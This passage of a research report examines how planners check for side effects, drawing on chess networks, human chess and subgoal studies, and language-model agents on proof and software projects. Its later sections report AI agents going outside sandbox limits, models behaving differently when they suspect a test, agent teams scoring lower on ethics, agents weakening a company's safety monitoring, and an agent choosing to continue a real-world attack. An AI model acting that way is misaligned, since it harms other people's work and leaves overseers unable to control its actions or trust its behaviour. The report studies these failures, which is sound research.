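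Training on such puzzles can make a network worse at chess. Miłosz and colleagues trained one copy of the network only on puzzles. Its accuracy on a set of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but it lost about 260 rating points, and in 1,000 games against the original it won 169 and lost 730. The copy may have learned to expect winning combinations that weren't there, because every puzzle contains one and most ordinary positions don't.

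A network without search can also fail to finish a game it is winning. Ruoss and colleagues treated every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so their network was trained to score a mate in three the same as a mate in five, and its scores didn't show which moves brought mate closer. Because the network also had no memory of its previous moves, it could start one winning plan and then switch to another. Each move scored well on its own, but the game could still end in a draw or even a loss. To prevent this, they had Stockfish, which searches ahead, choose the move whenever the network rated all of its top five moves as almost certain to win.

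### Lookahead inside a network

A network that plays without search might still look ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues investigated this in Leela's policy network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network didn't. In each, they looked for signs of the third half-move, the player's move after the opponent's reply.

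The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board, so the researchers could alter one square at a time. They replaced a square's numbers with those from a slightly different position, in which the correct move worked less well. Changing the square where the piece would land on the third half-move had a large enough effect to cut the correct move's probability from, say, 50% to 13%. Other squares had much smaller effects, except for the first move's destination and the square where the two positions differed.

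Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network that carries information from the destination square of the third half-move back to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this part to zero reduced the correct move's probability from, say, 50% to 18% or less. They also trained a simple program to read the third half-move's destination from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random settings.

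This is strong evidence that the network uses future moves to choose the present one, at least in difficult puzzles that it solves. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it does so in every position. They also examined only one line of play per puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares alternatives.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests and found effects from the fifth half-move and weak traces of the seventh, which seems to be near the limit of the network's lookahead. In puzzles with two good lines, disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it considers both. The results varied a lot with the type of position.

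Looking ahead correctly doesn't guarantee the right move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the same network would play if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong. Jenner and colleagues' tests still detected lookahead in these puzzles. The right move usually involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network replaced it with a quiet move.

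Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. To test this, they adjusted its internal numbers so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before. So the preference for safety explains many of the errors, but it also helps in some positions.

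In this report's terms, the network seems to have learned something like a standing constraint against risky moves, which sometimes overrides a correct forward check. The constraint is useful in ordinary games, where most sacrifices lose a piece. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a similar error in a newer Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. In one position, a queen capture gives immediate checkmate, but the network gives it a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They traced the checkmate's lower probability to a defensive consideration about another pawn, which can't matter once the game is over. Summary information can also produce this kind of false alarm.

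### Whether the checks were skipped or paid for in training

These networks need little computation per move because other programs did the searching beforehand. Stockfish took about 8,864 days of single-processor computing time to produce the judgements used to train Ruoss and colleagues' network. Monroe and colleagues trained their network on games in which an earlier Leela network had examined 600 positions for each move. The new network learned to predict how often this search had tried each move, which lets it use what the search found without repeating it.

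We can estimate when the network starts to save computation. Checking about 30 moves for 50 milliseconds each takes 1.5 seconds, so 8,864 days is enough to choose about 510 million moves. Even if training and running the network took no computation, it would have to play about 13 million games of 40 moves each before it saved any. A popular program can easily play that many games, but an agent that builds one factory can't spread the computation over millions of attempts.

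Miłosz and colleagues improved the network by having it play against itself without search and learn from the results and its own evaluations. The gain was at most about 17 points, and they warn that part of it may come from having picked the best of many versions. Because the network had already learned from search before this training, the experiment doesn't show how strong a network could become without it.

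Some of the checking still happens during play, as the evidence of internal lookahead shows, but some is missing, which leads to failures on long mates. The value network partly makes up for this by estimating how a position will turn out without planning the moves that lead there, much as random continuations do in games with a short effective horizon. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) gives an example involving a fortress, a position that the weaker side can defend indefinitely. The paper's network found the only move that reached a draw and correctly evaluated the position as drawn. A search that stops after 20 half-moves and counts the pieces might evaluate the stronger side as winning, because the count doesn't reflect that the extra pieces never achieve anything.

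Learned judgement is less reliable in unusual positions. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the puzzles where the network had dropped the right answer. On average, 93% of the search went to the correct move, so the training method would have taught the network the right answer if these positions had come up in training. They think the positions probably never did. The full program also finds the right move with enough search during play, but it has to search longer because the network wrongly favours cautious moves. As Millidge's argument implied, an agent with trained habits still has to plan in new situations.

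### How people decide when to think

People examine far fewer positions than chess programs do. Cognitive scientists have long debated whether experts succeed by searching more deeply or by recognising more patterns. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) summarises evidence on both sides. Evidence from players who thought aloud, and from models that van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) fitted to people's choices in simpler two-player games, suggests that experts generally search deeper. An older theory holds that experts remember many common groups of pieces and typical moves for them. The two explanations are compatible, because a player who recognises larger patterns can search deeper with the same effort. Remembered patterns are a form of amortisation, much like a network's evaluation.

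Russek and colleagues studied when players choose to think. They analysed 519 million moves from about 12.5 million games on the website Lichess. For each position, they had Stockfish choose a move after a search of depth one and again after a search of depth 15. They defined the benefit of computation as

ΔU = U(move from deep search) − U(move from shallow search),

where U is the player's chance of winning, also estimated from the deep search. If both searches choose the same move, ΔU is zero.

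Players spent longer on positions where ΔU was larger. A ΔU of 0.4 means that deeper thought could improve the chance of winning by 40 percentage points. As ΔU rose from 0 to 0.4, the average time per move rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games, or about 1% of the player's starting time in each. The link was modestly stronger for better players. Within individual games, the correlation between ΔU and thinking time was only about 0.1 to 0.2, so most of the variation in time had other causes.

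Because players can't know in advance whether thinking will change their minds, Russek and colleagues also calculated the expected benefit of thinking, treating the result of a deep search as uncertain. Suppose two moves appear to give winning chances of 60% and 55%, and each estimate has a standard deviation of ten percentage points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, finding out the true values raises the chance of winning by about 3.5 percentage points on average. If the second move appears to give only 20%, the gain is about 0.01 points, because further thought will almost never reverse the order.

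This expected benefit predicted thinking time better than ΔU did. Players thought longer even when the obvious move was right, if they couldn't have been sure of it. The model has an advantage over real players, since it uses the deep search to set the size of each uncertainty. Players must learn to sense which judgements are unreliable, and the study doesn't show how.

Thinking also uses up the clock. Russek and colleagues used the results of the games to estimate how much a player's chances fall as time runs out. Each extra second lowers those chances more when the player has already spent longer on the move, and when less time is left. A player who weighed this loss correctly against the benefit of thinking would think longer when the benefit was larger, but each further increase in benefit would add less thinking time. People showed this pattern overall, but they were slowest in the middle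 of the game, whereas the ideal player would have sped up steadily as the clock ran down.

The data are observational, and difficult positions may slow people down for other reasons. For example, people often take longer to choose when they have more options. Even so, the results fit the idea that players roughly judge where further checking is worthwhile and concentrate their effort there.

### How people choose subgoals

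People can also reduce the work of planning by choosing convenient subgoals. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who has to go from work to the post office and doesn't know the way. This person knows how to get to the café they visit every morning and can easily plan a route from there. Going through the café may take longer, but it requires less planning.

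In Correa and colleagues' model, the value of planning from a state s to a subgoal z is the average of

−(length of the route) − (time spent planning it).

The planner picks the sequence of subgoals with the highest total. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and 100 units of planning, while the route through the café takes 12 steps and 30 units. The totals are −110 and −42, so the planner goes through the café. The model chooses one set of subgoals for a whole environment, based on their average value over all the journeys the planner might make. Choosing these subgoals in advance is another form of amortisation.

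Whether a subgoal helps depends on how the planner searches. In a small grid, requiring a stop at the midpoint made two systematic search methods faster. It made a random walk slower, because the walk could easily have reached the destination without passing through the midpoint.

Correa and colleagues compared the model with others on 11,117 small networks of connected places. They then asked 806 people about their subgoals on 30 of these networks. Their model explained the answers better than two rival theories of what good subgoals are for. In one theory, people divide a task to describe the best solutions as briefly as possible, and in the other, they infer which places belong to the same region. The simple rule of choosing places that lie on many of the shortest routes matched the answers even better. Correa and colleagues' model helps explain why this rule works, since such places tend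 to make planning easier.

This supports the view that people consider the effort of planning when they choose subgoals, but it reveals little about how they check for side effects. On a journey like the one to the post office, a badly chosen subgoal, such as a stop at the café, can waste time but can't make the post office unreachable. To study checking, researchers could add subgoals that block later routes, then measure whether people avoid them and how much longer they take to plan.

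### What chess players and programs have in common

Strong players and programs both combine quick judgement with selective search, so neither examines the distant consequences of every move. People think longer when a decision is uncertain and important, and Leela concentrates its search on moves that look good based on its policy or the search results so far.

A network playing without search can't be selective in the same way, because it does the same amount of computation for an obvious recapture as for a mate in five, although its internal lookahead varies with the position. People can think for longer about a hard position, but they examine far fewer positions than a search program does in the same time.

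Selective checking may also miss a move that needs checking because the quick judgement rates it too low. Miłosz and colleagues found that their extra training led the network to choose many solutions it had ranked second or third, but none it had originally given a probability below about 5%. The network rarely tried such moves during self-play, so it had little chance to learn that they were good. Similarly, a planner that checks only the actions it already suspects of being harmful can keep missing harm from other actions.

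### Why chess may be a poor guide to other tasks

Chess has none of the unknown side effects that make checking hard elsewhere. The player sees the whole board, and every game ends with a clear result, so a program can learn from millions of complete games. Many moves are irreversible, and one mistake can lose the game, but the player can then start another. An agent that ruins its only factory can learn from its mistake too, but it suffers a much greater loss.

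Chess may in one respect exaggerate the need for checking, because the opponent looks for mistakes and will exploit any they notice. A factory has no opponent searching for the worst consequence of each decision, so many unchecked choices there may do no harm.

We also learn little from these studies about how much computation checking adds, because nearly all the programs and players were trying to win ordinary chess games. Researchers could measure this by adding a second goal, such as winning without losing the queen. They could then compare how much extra search a program like Stockfish needs with how much extra training a network needs to reach the same standard.

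## Experiments with and observation of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and reads the result before choosing the next. Nobody writes down everything these actions can affect, whereas chess has complete rules and designers give planning programs a list of effects. The evidence on how well these agents check their subgoals comes from tests in artificial worlds, companies' descriptions of large projects, and incidents.

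In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks. They describe models that solve very hard problems in one go but, over several hours, lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done, or drift away from the goal. They distinguish the agent from its harness, the software that carries out its actions, stores its notes and handles failures. The same model often completes longer tasks in a better harness, so a failure may reflect the harness more than the model's ability to plan.

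### Traps at the first step

Wang and colleagues, who proved how badly a planner can do if it relies on a local score, also tested such planners. Their agents answered questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of things linked by their relations. To find where a film's director was born, for example, an agent goes from the film to the director and then to the birthplace. Each question came with a piece of the graph guaranteed to contain a route to the answer. The agent could see every available move and where it led, so its failures were not due to missing information.

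The researchers looked for "myopic traps" among the possible first moves. A trap is a move that has one of the highest local scores but leaves the answer unreachable or much further away, while some other move still leads to the answer. They compared four ways of choosing moves. The single-step agent takes the move with the best local score, beam search keeps eight partial routes at a time, and the lookahead agent simulates two steps. The fourth, their own planner FLARE, simulates 16 routes of up to three steps and has a language model score whole routes against one another. It then makes the first move with the best average score and plans again. The default model was LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

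| Strategy | Took a trap at the first step | Reached the answer after an error | Average step of first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 5.4% | 1.6 |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% | 2.0 |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% | 2.8 |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% | 3.2 |

Looking ahead two steps more than halved the rate at which agents fell into traps, while widening a search guided by local scores raised it. The strategies did equally well when the researchers forced every agent to make a correct first move, and all failed when the researchers forced the agents into a trap.

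The rates for the first two strategies are high partly because the researchers identified traps using the same local score that these agents maximise, so the agents were bound to find the traps attractive. The 55.6% applies only when there is a trap and does not measure how common traps are elsewhere. Moving through a graph also changes only the agent's position. A bad move can lead nowhere, but it can't break something that another subgoal needs, so the experiment tests lookahead more directly than side-effect checks.

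FLARE raised accuracy from 59.8% to 71.8% on one set of questions, averaged over four models and two harnesses, and by 11 to 12 percentage points on two other sets. LLaMA 8B with FLARE beat the much larger GPT-4o without it in five of six comparisons, and came within 0.1 points in the sixth.

FLARE takes a lot of extra computation, since it may simulate 48 moves for each one it makes. In one set of tests, it used about 21,000 tokens to reach an accuracy of 74.9%. A language model limits the search by proposing at most eight moves to consider in each position. Without this limit, FLARE needed 61,000 tokens for similar accuracy. FLARE also reuses the score of an earlier route if a new one is similar enough, and without this it needed 34,000 tokens. The single-step agent uses far fewer tokens than FLARE, but it hardly improves when it is allowed more.

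### Whether written reasoning is greedy

Wang and colleagues regard step-by-step written reasoning as greedy, like the single-step agent's choices. This may be true of the 2024 models they tested on the graphs. But Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* describes how OpenAI's o1, released that year, began a line of models trained to reason for thousands of tokens before they answer. Such a model can write that an action would use up a part it needs later, compare an alternative, and choose differently before acting. It still takes the action it rates highest, but the rating now includes a check of how the action affects later steps.

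One of Wang and colleagues' own results suggests that this matters. They also tested agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks in which some plausible actions lead to irreversible dead ends. An ordinary agent that alternates between reasoning and acting succeeded in 61.3% of tasks, and in 77.8% with FLARE. A model trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without FLARE. The last two results differ by less than one task out of the 200 tested.

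Wang and colleagues say this trained model has partial lookahead. Its success is consistent with the chess results, in which training replaced much of the search. Researchers could test whether a current model reasons greedily by giving it the same traps and varying how long it may reason. If longer reasoning improved only the local score, the model would fall into as many traps as before.

### How errors accumulate over a long task

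Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability p, errors are independent, and any error ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. With p = 0.99, an agent completes 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps 0.004% of the time. To complete 1,000 steps nine times out of ten, it must average no more than about one error per 9,500 steps.

Now suppose that a check after each step catches a fraction c of the errors and never rejects a correct step, and that the agent repeats any step that fails. The probability that a step ends up correct is

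q = p/[1 − c(1 − p)].

With p = 0.99 and c = 0.9, q is about 0.999, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. The agent has to repeat only about one step in 110.

Checking only at the end is much less efficient than checking at every boundary, even if the final check is perfect. The agent would need about 23,000 attempts on average, or 23 million steps, to get through 1,000 steps without an error. With a perfect check at every boundary, it needs about 1,010 steps and 1,010 checks. The boundary checks would save computation even if each took 20,000 times as much as a step. Chen and colleagues find the same pattern in the research they survey. A single pass or fail at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer, so researchers try to judge individual steps in both training and testing.

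The assumption that errors are independent is often wrong. An agent that has misunderstood the goal may make the same mistake at every step. If the checker is another copy of the same model, it may share the misunderstanding and catch almost nothing. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves unless they get outside feedback, such as a test result.

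The calculation also assumes that the agent can repeat a failed step. If the step destroys something, the agent has to check it beforehand by predicting its effects. But not every error is fatal. FLARE raised the rate of recovery after a first error from 5.4% to 29.7%.

Checking each step perfectly may not be enough, because individually correct steps can still conflict, as three errands can when they share a tank of fuel. Whether checks between steps protect the whole job depends on how the steps interact, and mathematical proofs are unusually favourable in this respect.

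### Fermat's Last Theorem in 29,500 pieces

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by dozens of agents running its model Claude. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, so the agents had to rewrite known mathematics with every step filled in, including much of the published work that Wiles relied on. They finished in 11 days, after writing 13 million lines. The final proof uses 29,500 of the 30,300 intermediate theorems they proved.

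In earlier, failed attempts, the agents made some progress but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Lean could reject a faulty proof, but it couldn't identify which theorem an agent should prove next. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, describes as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Prove2Me records which theorems depend on which, so an agent can choose a piece of work without remembering the whole project.

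Prove2Me also stores each statement separately from its proof. This speeds up Lean, and an agent that needs a theorem only has to read its statement. The statement works like the summary information in planning programs, except that it never raises a false alarm, because it contains everything that other proofs may rely on.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that Lean checked the finished proof, which contains no placeholders for missing steps and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate program confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics. Lean can't make that comparison because it only checks the proof of whatever statement it is given. The only mathematical input from people was occasional instructions about priorities, such as finishing a particular theorem soon.

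*Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) reports that Anthropic then repeated the job with 1,000 agents, which used ordinary programming tools instead of Prove2Me and finished in 28.7 hours. People supplied the final theorem and 59 intermediate statements to prove, a short outline of the standard approach, the definitions, and 47 lemmas from the earlier work. A result counted only once Lean accepted it.

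One agent led the other 999. Within ten minutes it set up a shared database for assigning tasks, publishing plans and recording finished work. After about 27 minutes, it postponed 47 statements that the helpers considered too hard for the time available. It moved nearly everyone to ten others, which they proved in about 70 minutes. The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which Wiles's proof depends on. One agent had estimated the chance of finishing it at below 1%. The leader eventually assigned about 750 helpers to it, and they split it into 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep. They finished it after 28.4 hours, and Lean confirmed the whole proof 18 minutes later.

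The first run used about six billion output tokens, and the second about two billion. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* gives a price of $40 per million output tokens for the model used in the second run, so that run's output would cost a customer about $80,000. If the agents read 14 times as much as they wrote, as agents did in a software project described below, the input would add about $230,000 at the standard price of $8 per million tokens.

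These figures don't measure how much of the computation was checking. The 18 minutes at the end are about 1% of the second run, but Lean had been checking pieces throughout. They also don't measure how much the agents improved between the runs, because the second team started with lemmas and an outline that the first didn't have.

### Fifteen thousand pages of group theory

Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a larger job of the same kind, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians published the original proof in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Engineers and mathematicians at Axiom Math directed dozens of agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

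People did more to organise this work than they did in the second Fermat run. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the system divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) reports 100 milestones and 2.05 million formal declarations.

The agents found 34 major logical deviations in the published proofs, 虎嗅网 reports. One was in a 1986 proof of the unbalanced group theorem. The proof relied on a claim that the agents disproved by finding a group that contradicts it. The team then worked with the mathematicians Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to prove a new theorem that closed the gap. Later work had depended on the faulty proof for 40 years, even though experts had read it. The classification survived because the theorem itself was true.

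### Why proofs divide so well

Proving one theorem never makes another false, so in STRIPS terms the delete lists are empty. Finding the proofs can still be extremely hard, but the agents don't have to search for harmful interactions between finished theorems. It is enough for Lean to check each theorem locally, and the number of checks grows only with the number of theorems.

Definitions are an exception, because if an agent changes one after others have built on it, their proofs may stop working. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, describes how Axiom Math's agents translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean. A central worry at first was whether the company could keep so many connected definitions consistent. It gave the agents a loose hierarchy and let them find tasks that they could do in parallel.

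Lean's guarantee also has limits. Lean uses a small program called the kernel to check each proof, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs. Programmers have therefore written versions of the kernel in several languages, since the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. A correct proof may also be of little use to anybody else. PulseAugur's *AI struggles with reusable math formalizations despite closing proof gaps* summarises a case in which a model's version of a theorem compiled without errors, but experts found serious problems with its definitions, generality and organisation. Lean had checked the goal that the agent was given, but these problems affect future work that nobody had described to the agent.

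### Large jobs without a proof checker

In ordinary software, new code can easily break existing code. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. After nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost $20,000, the agents had produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines that could build the Linux kernel.

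Raymond (2026), in *AIが“一から”Cコンパイラを作る 16体のClaudeチームが成功*, reports that later in the project, new features often broke existing ones. Carlini responded by adding strict regression tests, which rerun old tests after every change. Running all of them took too long, so the agents could run a fixed sample instead. Sampling saves computation but can miss broken features. A sample containing a tenth of the tests, chosen without regard to the change, has a 90% chance of missing the damage if the change breaks one test, and about a 35% chance if it breaks ten.

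The compiler passed about 99% of a demanding standard test suite, but its code and output were below expert quality. Unlike a Lean proof, which holds for every case its statement covers, tests check only the cases somebody thought of. The agents read about two billion tokens and wrote about 140 million, a ratio of 14 to one. Some of that reading was presumably to find out what a change would affect, but the totals don't show how much.

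The software company Cursor found that agents given no structure avoided interfering with each other by making small, safe changes, and that none took on the hard parts or responsibility for the whole. A strict standing constraint also leads agents to attempt too little. Cursor then assigned separate roles, with a planner to set out the work, an executor responsible for finishing it, and workers for individual tasks. Wilson Lin writes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that a web browser the company's agents built from scratch worked as a proof of concept but was far from polished software.

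Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo* describes a more recent and larger project, in which more than 1,000 agents wrote, tested and reviewed a prototype operating system over eight days. The system starts on a laptop, and it is strong evidence that agents can coordinate thousands of interacting changes without formal proofs. But showing that a prototype works doesn't establish the rate of undetected faults, so we can't compare its reliability with that of the Fermat proof.

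Calling on a stronger model only occasionally is cheaper. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* describes a smaller model that does the work and consults a larger one about once per task. On a set of programming problems, the pair achieved about 92% of the larger model's performance at 63% of its cost. This suggests that a planner can reserve its most careful judgement for a few decisions, as chess players do. However, the comparison doesn't include the smaller model on its own, so it is unclear how much the advice contributed.

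### Damage outside the assigned task

In all these projects, a fault counts against the result the agents are trying to produce, but agents have less reason to notice damage to something outside their task. Anthropic tested for one kind of overreach in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which an agent could solve only by going outside the limits set for it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went outside its limits in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

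A stronger standing constraint from training probably explains this fall better than improved prediction does. An agent doesn't need to look many steps ahead to recognise an explicit limit, and the newer models are more capable of getting round one. Obeying the constraint may require little computation, but in most of these scenarios it meant leaving the task unsolved. The result may also overstate how well the models behave in normal use, because Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than earlier Claude models did.

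Splitting a job among agents can weaken ethical constraints. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, which theslowai summarises, compared teams with single agents in 12 scenarios, ten in a simulated consultancy and two in a software team. The teams scored higher on the business goal and lower on ethics, though each agent had passed Anthropic's alignment tests on its own. Each agent may see only its own part of the job and leave wider effects to the others, or the agents may encourage one another to put the goal first. The scores alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

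Different agents' goals may also be incompatible from the start. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of Claude received contradictory tasks on one shared server. No plan could satisfy all three users, however much checking the agents did. An agent that detects such a conflict can prevent wasted work by reporting it, but a truce between the agents doesn't give the users what they asked for.

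### Failing to foresee harm and not caring about it

An agent may cause harm because it didn't predict the effect, or because it predicted the effect and gave it no weight. Suppose an agent needs disk space and deletes a folder that another team is using. The deletion looks the same in both cases, but checking further ahead would have prevented it only in the first. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents pursuing routine tasks had weakened its safety monitoring, and said it had no satisfying explanation.

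An agent's written reasoning sometimes shows whether more lookahead would have prevented a harmful action. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that reasoned that it should continue a real-world attack and cited other agents' actions as justification. More lookahead would not have helped there, because the agent had already considered whether to stop. Reasoning that never mentions an effect is weaker evidence, because the agent may have failed to predict the effect or may have predicted it without writing it down.

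Researchers could learn more by asking the same model, in a separate session, what the action would do. A wrong answer would suggest that the model couldn't foresee the effect. If the model answered correctly, researchers would know only that it had the necessary knowledge, which it may not have used during the task.

A better test would vary who is harmed by the same side effect. In one version, deleting the folder would ruin a later step of the agent's own task, and in the other, only the other team's work. If the agent avoids the deletion only in the first version, it can evidently predict the effect, as long as the folder's use is equally easy to discover in both. If it deletes the folder in both versions, researchers could give it more time to reason. If it then keeps the folder only when its own task depends on it, it had previously checked too little to protect its own task, and extra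 computation alone did not make it protect the other team's work.
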